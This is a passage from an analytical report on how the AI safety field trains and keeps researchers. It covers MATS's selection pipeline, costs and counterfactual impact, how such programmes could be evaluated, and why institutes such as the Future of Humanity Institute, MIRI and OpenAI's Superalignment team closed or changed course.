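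Few people go through every step. Among 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, public profiles show that 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did one afterwards. For the 218 from MATS, the shares were 15% and 7%. Fellows from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, were more likely to continue, and 20% went on to another fellowship. Thirteen people had done both MATS and SPAR, and seven had done both MATS and ARENA. Courses like BlueDot's probably aren't counted as fellowships here, but most fellows in the mentored programmes clearly hadn't done another fellowship before.

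### How MATS chooses and supports its fellows

MATS has trained more than 630 researchers and has published unusually detailed figures on whom it admits. Its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The numbers below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
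|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Each stream used to review its own applicants. In summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review before the streams made their choices. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, which most people applied to, MATS combined the scores like this:

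score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance was 1 for experience that directly matched the chosen streams, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for anything more distant. An applicant with 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical skills and 6 for soft skills would total 7.35 with directly relevant experience, but 5.75 with distant experience. An applicant with directly relevant experience and the same other scores would need only 4.8 for research to reach 5.75.

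MATS says roughly the top 600 advanced on this score, so the other 200 or so who reached the streams probably got there as exceptions. Applicants then chose which mentors to apply to. The streams set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted, so mentors still made the final selection.

The central score predicts those choices moderately well. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that if one applicant ranked by a stream and one ranked by none are picked at random from the empirical track, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 82% is partly circular, because a low score stopped most applicants from reaching a mentor. Among those who did reach one, the figure is 68%.

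Predicting who will do well as a fellow is harder. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors then rated them. These results are weak partly because mentors rate only the people they admitted, who are more alike than the applicants as a whole. MATS still concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that precise ranking near the top is largely guesswork.

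There is no evidence yet that central review chooses better fellows. According to MATS (2026), average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS had centralised part of the process for the ninth. MATS did not yet have ratings for the summer 2026 cohort when it did this analysis. Central review more clearly helps mentors, who have fewer applications to read.

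The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

In summer 2026, each MATS fellow received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and a larger computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work. Over 12 weeks, the stipend and the maximum computing budget come to about $62,000.

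Many fellows then continue for another six to 12 months. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered $7,680 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing during this extension, or about $188,000 for a full year, far more than the initial programme costs. MATS has variously said that roughly 80% of applicants get an extension, that over 80% of fellows get one, and that about 75% continue. These figures probably come from different cohorts, since they could describe the same one only if almost everyone applied. MATS has also announced a residency of six to 24 months for more ambitious projects.

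### Why mentors limit growth

MATS has more trouble finding mentors than applicants. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort, in winter 2024–25, to 2,210 for the tenth. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, who are mostly researchers with full-time jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, and describes mentors as the programme's main clients.

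Mentoring takes up a lot of a researcher's week. In one theoretical stream, the mentor meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour weekly group meeting. With four fellows, that takes six hours a week, not counting time spent reading drafts and answering messages. Those hours come out of the mentor's own research, so a fellowship has to make fellows productive enough to compensate for the loss.

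MATS could give each mentor more fellows, but its 2024 alumni survey suggests that this would make the programme worse. Of those who replied, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The less helpful mentors were generally those with very little time or experience. However, 82% said the same about their peers, who would not be scarcer in a larger cohort. A programme short of mentors might therefore still do some good by bringing newcomers together.

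Other arrangements make mentors' time go further. Research managers take over some of the planning. In the largest stream, researchers from several organisations share one application process and supervise projects together, so a fellow can learn from more than one of them. Some mentors also take far more fellows than average, such as Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind and has worked with about 60.

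Fellows can become mentors, as Hobbhahn has, but they need experience first. If one fellow in ten became a mentor after three years, the summer 2026 cohort would supply 12 new mentors in 2029. Meanwhile, MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, which requires either more mentors or more of each mentor's time.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

A mentor who can take only one or two people out of hundreds will choose the most promising, who are also the most likely to find another way into the field if rejected. If they later do well, some of their success is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did.

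The best-known figure on MATS's results comes from a 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, in which 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control. This included 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who did research independently. One respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The survey received replies from 72 alumni, a response rate of 46%.

To turn such a figure into an effect, let p₁ be the share of fellows who end up in the field and p₀ the share of the same fellows who would have ended up there without the programme. If 100 fellows take part, p₁ is 78% and p₀ is 60%, then 78 enter the field but only 18 of them do so because of the programme. If each place costs C, the cost of one additional researcher is:

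C ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

The table uses an assumed cost of $50,000 per place, a round figure for a programme of about three months, including some staff costs but no extension.

| p₀ | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | $64,000 |
| 20% | 58 | $86,000 |
| 40% | 38 | $132,000 |
| 60% | 18 | $278,000 |
| 70% | 8 | $625,000 |
| 75% | 3 | $1.7 million |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very fast as p₀ approaches p₁. A funder who mistakes a p₀ of 20% for 40% misjudges the cost by about half, but confusing 60% with 75% changes the estimate sixfold. Highly selective programmes probably have a high p₀, where small errors change the estimate most. If p₀ equals p₁, the programme adds nobody. p₀ could even be higher than p₁ if the fellowship put some people off or delayed them. One MATS alumnus found the experience slightly negative and said that it had slowed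 their involvement in the field.

The 78% is uncertain too. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported working in the field. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't reply did such work, and 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, and alumni who are still in the field have more reason to answer. The share also depends on whether independent researchers count, since the survey summary doesn't show how many had secure funding. Excluding them lowers p₁ to 49%, which, with a p₀ of 40%, would raise the cost of an additional researcher from $132,000 to about $556,000.

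The survey doesn't measure p₀ directly. About 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already strongly committed. That doesn't mean 30% would have entered the field anyway, because a committed person may still need a mentor. The survey's other 78% figure is the share who thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is about publications, not careers, and someone who answers "possibly" may think it more likely that the work would have appeared anyway.

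Even a good estimate of p₀ would not show whether someone else would have filled the job. Suppose MATS helps an alumna get a post at an institute that would otherwise have hired an equally good applicant. She has gained a job, but the institute has the same number of researchers. If half of all additional fellows take posts that somebody equally good would have filled, the cost of adding one researcher to the field doubles. None of the large programmes has published evidence on this. 80,000 Hours has come closest, with 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

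The formula also leaves out speed. Kidd has said that MATS exists to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible and doesn't have to be the only reason they get hired. Starting sooner can be valuable. Suppose only research done within the next ten years helps, and MATS brings forward by six months the careers of those who would have come anyway. With p₁ and p₀ both at 78%, 100 fellows would still add 39 years of research, at a cost of about $128,000 per added year, excluding salaries. If p₀ were 60% instead, they would add 210 years, and the cost would fall to about $24,000 per added year.

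The evidence on speed is also thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These figures rest on alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS. Hobbhahn's view that Apollo would not exist without MATS deserves more weight than most, because he founded Apollo and knows what he was planning at the time. But his case is exceptional, and MATS understandably quotes it often.

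### What other surveys add

Later figures from MATS are higher but don't measure its effect any better. MATS now says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations. In one notice, MATS says the 80% covers people who graduated before 2025. This excludes recent fellows who are still on an extension, but the figure is still an estimate of p₁.

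In 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies. It gives no response rate, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact. The share of respondents in each cohort who worked at an AI safety organisation is between 50% and 80% or more in the summary, but 83% to 100% in the accompanying table. The same table puts 50% to 100% of each cohort at a frontier AI company, which is hard to believe, since it would mean that most respondents worked at both kinds of organisation at once. The employment figures are therefore best ignored until MATS explains them.

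Alumni's explanations of how MATS helped are more useful. In the 2025 survey, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The summary gives skills less emphasis than connections and credentials, although skills were the most common answer. The distinction between skills and credentials matters for p₀. If fellows become better researchers, the field gains even when it would have hired them anyway, whereas fellows who mainly get a better CV may only move ahead of other applicants. A credential can still save employers time, because a competitive programme has already assessed the applicant.

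The 647 profiles mentioned earlier cover far more programmes than any alumni survey and don't depend on people replying. The person who compiled them found that a similar proportion were still in AI safety to the one MATS reports, and that about 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. He considers the results only a rough guide because he judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and used AI tools to extract some of the data. The dataset can show where fellows go, but it includes no rejected applicants to compare them with.

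In 2023, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. People named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Only six people (2%) named MATS, though it was still small then and many respondents would have started their careers before it existed.

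This is decent evidence that programmes influence people, but it can't be used to estimate p₀. Bergal's team chose people who already did relevant work or seemed likely to, so it didn't hear from people who attended the same programmes and then left the field. Those who named a programme as an influence might also have entered the field without it. If 60 of 100 researchers name a programme and half of those 60 would have entered anyway, the programmes added 30 people. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes thought they would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but credited a grant and a fellowship with making them useful much sooner.

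The survey also suggests that much of the persuasion happens early. If a university group has already convinced a student to work on AI safety, a fellowship that admits her two years later may improve her skills without changing whether she enters the field. Evaluators who give both programmes full credit for her would count her twice.

Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to estimate directly how many additional researchers AI Safety Camp produces. Newcomers at the camp work in teams on research projects. The camp commissioned the assessment and reported a preliminary result of one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Even $30,000 is less than half the lowest cost per researcher in the table for a $50,000 place.

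In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp sought $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends. By Arb's estimate, that sum would produce 10 to 25 new researchers. The stipend budget would cover around 190 people, so for the estimate to hold, between 5% and 13% of them would have to become researchers because of the camp. That is a modest claim for a cheap programme, but the effect would be too small to see in a simple count of alumni. Arb pointed out that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and that those who seemed to enter the field through the camp may not have needed it. The camp's low cost depends on people working for little or no pay.

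### Missing comparison groups

All of these studies lack a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. An evaluator with no stake in the field audited 17 programmes in 2026, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate behind their claims about alumni, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

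BlueDot's headline figure was that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it didn't define an impactful role or state how many graduates the figure covered. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI Safety Fundamentals course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested, so its organisers never learn which of the participants' later steps depended on it. 80,000 Hours assumed that the courses made people about 10% more likely to enter the field, which is reasonable but isn't a measurement of the courses' effect.

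Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. He thought these investigations might be better than an independent study, because few evaluators have the specialist knowledge needed to judge AI safety research. He would still prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but thought such a team would be hard to recruit. Others objected that understanding AI safety doesn't make someone good at measuring impact, and that a funder choosing between grants is trying to answer a different question from an independent evaluator. The unpublished evaluations may well have improved Coefficient Giving's decisions, but they can't help other donors, applicants or rival programmes.

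ML4Good, which runs short training camps, published an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, so at least some of the missing information already existed. A member of its team said that the audit had prompted it to publish. The assessment included a response rate and a cost per outcome, and ML4Good promised to track rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Another member of the ML4Good team made the more basic objection that the camps mainly exist for the best three people in a group of 15, who may have more impact than the other 12 together. Comparing the last person admitted with the first one rejected would provide little information about those three. The evaluator answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible. The best three don't count as additional researchers if they would all have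 entered the field anyway, but if one of them founds a large institute two years earlier because of the camp, that could outweigh everything else the camp does.

### Following applicants near the cut-off

Economists have studied the same problem in other fields. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, focusing on those near the funding line. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. This implies that a typical winner would have published about five papers without the fellowship, so counting all six as its result would greatly overstate its effect.

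This method, called regression discontinuity, works because reviewers can't judge applicants very precisely. Applicants who score just above the cutoff get a fellowship and those just below don't, although the two groups are almost equally good. If the share who later work in the field jumps at the cutoff, the fellowship is the most likely cause.

The weak predictions from MATS applications suggest that the method would suit AI safety. So does a small exercise in which a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and reassessed them some time later. The senior researcher had first rated one of the two best performers somewhat above average and the other below average.

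MATS used a central score to decide who could apply to mentors, but scoring just above the cutoff made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. Among empirical-track applicants who advanced by the normal route, no stream ranked any of the 14 with the lowest scores. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would therefore show nothing about the fellowship's effect.

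The mentors' rankings are more promising. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If a mentor with two places ranked five people, the second and third are probably close in ability. A study could compare such pairs across many streams and look up everyone's job 18 months after the decision. Much of that information is public, so the study wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. Applicants would need to consent to the use of their data, or MATS would need another legal basis for using it.

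One cohort is too small to measure a fellowship's effect precisely. Suppose 78% of those who received offers later worked in the field, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list. The margin of error on that difference of 18 percentage points would be about 14 points either way. If each place cost $50,000, an additional researcher could cost anywhere from about $160,000 to $1.3 million. Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take around 300 people in each group, and a full discontinuity analysis would need more. MATS would have to combine several cohorts, or several programmes would have to pool their data and agree on what counts as working in AI safety.

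Many unsuccessful applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Suppose that 78% of applicants just above the acceptance line enter the field and 66% of those just below it do, a difference of 12 points. If 95% of the first group take part in MATS and 20% of the second group get in later, the offer raised participation by only 75 points, so the effect of taking part is about 16 points (12 ÷ 0.75). Other unsuccessful applicants may go to Astra or SPAR instead. In that case, comparing the two groups would measure how much better MATS is than applicants' next choice, which matters to someone choosing between programmes but understates the combined effect of fellowships.

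A lottery would give stronger evidence. Mentors could choose most of their fellows as usual and draw lots for the last few places among people they consider equally good. Kidd has argued against randomising a cohort because he thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, weaker fellows would waste mentors' time, and volunteers wouldn't accept people they hadn't chosen. He also points out that the most important results, such as new organisations, often take 6 to 18 months to appear. A lottery limited to equally ranked applicants would address some of these objections, though mentors may not believe that any two applicants are equal.

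A study of past applicants is still possible and wouldn't affect admissions. MATS already has application data from the sixth cohort onwards, and 18 months have passed since it accepted or rejected applicants in 2024.

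## Research institutes: forms, successes and closures

Fellows who stay in AI safety need an employer, and outside the AI companies this is usually an institute. An institute can give its researchers a new question when they finish the old one, whereas a grant-funded project ends when its money runs out or its question is answered. People from many organisations work side by side in shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, but most have an employer elsewhere who decides what they work on.

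Researchers lose their employer when an institute closes, but only their workspace when a shared office does. The Future of Humanity Institute shared Trajan House in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. When the university closed the institute in 2024, one researcher heard the news from an IT worker who told him to return his computer. The building's other tenants kept their jobs.

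Some organisations are harder to classify. Constellation rents out desks but also runs fellowships. AI Impacts, which collects expert opinion on the future of AI, has had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as its fiscal sponsor, according to MIRI. Such a group can set its own research agenda, as an institute does, but is not yet a separate legal entity.

### Four forms

| Form | Who can close it | Who owns the results | Pay | Access to the newest models |
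|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofit | Its board, or in practice a main funder that leaves | The nonprofit, which usually publishes them | Whatever its donors will support | By agreement with each company |
| University centre | The university or the host faculty | Researchers can generally publish; the university often claims patents | University scales, even when a donor pays | Usually that of an ordinary customer |
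| Company team | The company's management | The company, which can hold back a paper | Usually the highest, often including shares | Usually the best, but it varies within companies |
| Government institute | Ministers or the department above it | Usually the government | Public-sector scales, sometimes with supplements | By agreement, often voluntary |

A university centre has to follow its host's rules even when a donor funds it. The Future of Humanity Institute had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay structure, and found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. An independent nonprofit can set its own pay and hiring rules, but has to handle its own payroll, contracts and legal risks.

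A government can change an institute's purpose without closing it. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept working on advanced AI. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, was still its head of safety after the change.

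### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. For the first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg (2024), recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. A reinsurance company that wanted research on risk in its industry supplied about a fifth of the institute's income up to 2016.

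The Future of Humanity Institute found it much easier to raise money after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. At its peak, the institute had about 40 staff.

The institute left a large part of that grant unspent. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and researchers who left were hard to replace. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

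In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. For example, Sandberg reports that staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A donor also offered to pay for expanding the institute's COVID forecasts to the whole world, but this never happened because accepting the money and hiring outside software engineers proved too difficult within the university.

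Other accounts put part of the blame on the institute. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes an organisation that had outgrown its host university and irritated it in small ways. For example, staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that the institute put too little effort into those relations.

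Two later scandals probably made a rescue harder, but they can't have caused the freeze, which began at least two years earlier. FTX, whose founder had been courting the institute's staff and allies, collapsed in late 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he wrote in 1996. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, the university later said that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement about reviewing its research structures, so the faculty's account is largely missing.

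The best-supported explanation for the closure is therefore that relations broke down between the institute and its host, which controlled hiring. Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or a college, and leaving Oxford altogether, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

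### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI had no host institution, and its own leaders ended its main research programmes because they no longer expected them to work in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 effort had "largely failed".

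In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for prioritising policy and public communication. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI's leaders expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note attached to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she thought technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected to the pessimism, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure would be weak evidence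 that the problem can't be solved in time, though it could still be a good reason for those people to try something else.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or acting as its fiscal sponsor, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision process and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. One outside supporter had drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team decided that a separate home would be healthier, because the team could raise money and choose its own research there.

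MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough to operate for just over two years, so lack of money didn't force the change. Some of this reserve existed because the institute had already cut its yearly spending from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance.

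The new strategy has attracted donors. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the institute raised $3.4 million in its first fundraiser for six years, short of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These sums and the $10 million that MIRI had expected to hold at the end of 2025 total about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its 2026 rate of spending.

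### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reportedly never gave the team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including that of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

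On this account, the cause was a conflict over priorities in which management controlled all the resources. The Superalignment team had to ask OpenAI for computing power and could not enforce the company's public promise, whereas a nonprofit that has received a grant can keep working while it argues with the donor. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have closed the team if the team's leaders had stayed.

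Most of the evidence comes from people who resigned. Others had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them. The silence of other team members before then is therefore poor evidence that they disagreed with Leike.

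OpenAI continued safety research after closing the team, and McAleese still counted technical safety staff there in 2025. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his work there. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the team's research OpenAI continued, because a company doesn't have to publish unfinished results or explain why it stopped a project.

### Institutes that grew out of others

Allan Dafoe started the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2017 as a research programme within the Future of Humanity Institute, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit. McAleese put its staff at 40 full-time equivalents by 2025, about as many people as the whole institute had employed at its peak.

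The two groups had shared an employer and a subject, so the contrast supports the view that the faculty's rules were a large part of the problem. It isn't proof, because a team able to organise its own departure may also have been better managed. Not all university centres end this way. McAleese's list in 2025 still included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up at Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016.

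The evaluation group METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. METR became a separate organisation in 2023, and by 2025 it had about 31 full-time equivalent staff, while the Alignment Research Center had about four. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, now runs the Center, which works on theory. The split probably suited both organisations, because testing models takes engineers and agreements with AI companies, which a few theorists can do without.

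Other nonprofits have started with help from an existing one. Apollo Research received administrative support from another nonprofit in its early days and had about 19 full-time-equivalent staff by 2025. This arrangement lets founders begin research before they have built a finance department, and leaves less to wind up if the organisation fails.

Some independent institutes, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, have grown without splitting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists robustness, deception and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) among the subjects for FAR.AI's larger team.

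A new institute can also weaken an existing one, which a count of new organisations would not show. Resolution gave the field another employer, but Britain's AI Security Institute lost its chief scientist to it.

### How many organisations survive

The three institutes above ended for different reasons, but none had run out of money. This may be true only of the endings that people write about. Former staff and journalists had good reason to record what happened to a famous institute, but a three-person group that lost its only grant in 2019 may have left only a defunct website.

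The same problem affects McAleese's list of technical organisations. Of its 70 entries, 67 (96%) were still active in 2025. He recorded only three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and a research group at New York University. Some technical safety groups very likely closed between 2000 and 2023 too, but McAleese used web searches, which work much better for groups that still exist.

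The list may be missing many organisations that closed. By 2025 its 70 entries had been active for a combined total of about 280 years, and three had closed, a rate of about 1% a year. If that rate were correct and constant, the average organisation would last more than 90 years, which is not plausible for small groups that depend on short grants. If the list had missed 30 groups that opened and closed, the share still active would be 67 out of 100 rather than 67 out of 70.

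Most of the 70 organisations are also young, with 45 founded in 2022 or later and 20 of those in 2024 or 2025. Many have therefore hardly had time to fail. Two of the five founded before 2016 have closed. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how much the 96% depends on newer organisations.

The list also mixes entries that end in different ways. OpenAI is a single entry dating from 2016, so the loss of its Superalignment team doesn't appear. Some entries are one researcher or one professor's group, and last as long as that person stays interested. The list counts MIRI as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as a non-technical one that began the same year. Treating this as a change of purpose instead of a closure would raise the number of survivors to 68.

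A fair estimate of the survival rate would start from lists made before anyone knew which organisations would last. A researcher could use McAleese's 2022 list or funders' old grant records, which Manifund has been collecting, though the grant records would miss groups that never won a grant. The researcher could then find out what became of every organisation recorded for a given year, including those that no longer have a website.

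The calculation would then have to allow for age. Let n₁ be the number of organisations that the researcher can follow through their first year and d₁ the number of these that close during it, with n₂ and d₂ for the second year, and so on. The share that survives t years is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Suppose 5 of 50 organisations close in their first year. Another 5 survive that year but are too new to follow further, and 4 of the remaining 40 close in their second year. The two-year survival rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The 5 new organisations count towards the first year's rate but not the second's, so having many recently founded organisations can't raise the long-term rate, whereas it does in McAleese's list.

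The researcher would also need rules for mergers, departures from a host and changes of purpose, and would need to treat company teams separately. The researcher should record why each group closed, because not every closure is a failure. Sandberg warns that an institute can lose its mission and go on using resources that others could use better. If a group closes because a larger institute has hired its staff to continue the same research, the closure still lowers the survival rate.

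## What makes a research community last

Research can outlive the institute where it began. The Future of Humanity Institute's governance team had been a separate nonprofit for more than two years when the institute closed. The field as a whole is a durable research community if it would keep producing and correcting results after losing a founder, its main funder or a favoured approach.

A large field can still be fragile. If a field has 1,000 researchers on one-year grants from the same donor, most of them could be looking for other work within a year of the donor leaving. A field with 100 researchers in permanent posts at 30 universities is smaller but doesn't depend on a single donor. A large budget doesn't guarantee that a field will last either, because a well-funded field can work on a mistaken idea for years without anyone finding the mistake.

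Nobody can remove a field's founder or funder just to see what happens, so an observer has to rely on indirect signs. Five markers are fairly easy to look for:

- permanent posts, which keep people in the field when a grant ends
- a steady supply of doctoral students to replace those who leave
- journals or conferences with reviewers from outside the group
- results that other people build on, including people who don't share the group's aims
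- mistakes that researchers correct in public

A field can have posts, students and journals and still be wrong, so the last two markers matter even when a field looks well established.

### Three sociological accounts

In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane described informal networks of productive scientists who work in different places but follow one another's research closely. Each leads a small group of collaborators and students, so a few people connect most of the field. Crane studied two fields, a branch of algebra and research on the spread of farming innovations. In her account, a new field grows slowly at first, then quickly as its leaders recruit students, and then slows as the original ideas run out or researchers split over them. If she is right, losing a few central people does more damage than losing many others, and a field fades unless someone finds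 new problems.

Later models divide this growth into stages of organisation. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* lists four: a loose grouping, a network of researchers who communicate, clusters who work together, and a specialty. *The development of a scientific specialty*, by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), uses this kind of model to trace molecular biology back to the phage group, a circle around the physicist Max Delbrück that studied viruses that infect bacteria. According to Edgar and Wood, who worked on the same viruses, many later leaders of molecular biology had been graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in the group. The model predicts that a field can survive the loss of its founders once their former students hold posts elsewhere and train students of their own.

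Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare new fields to social movements. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Their theory has four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to begin when high-status researchers are unhappy with the mainstream of their field.
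2. It is more likely to succeed if it can get funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. It does better the more places it has, such as laboratories and conferences, where members can spend time with possible recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that appeals to people already working in the field.

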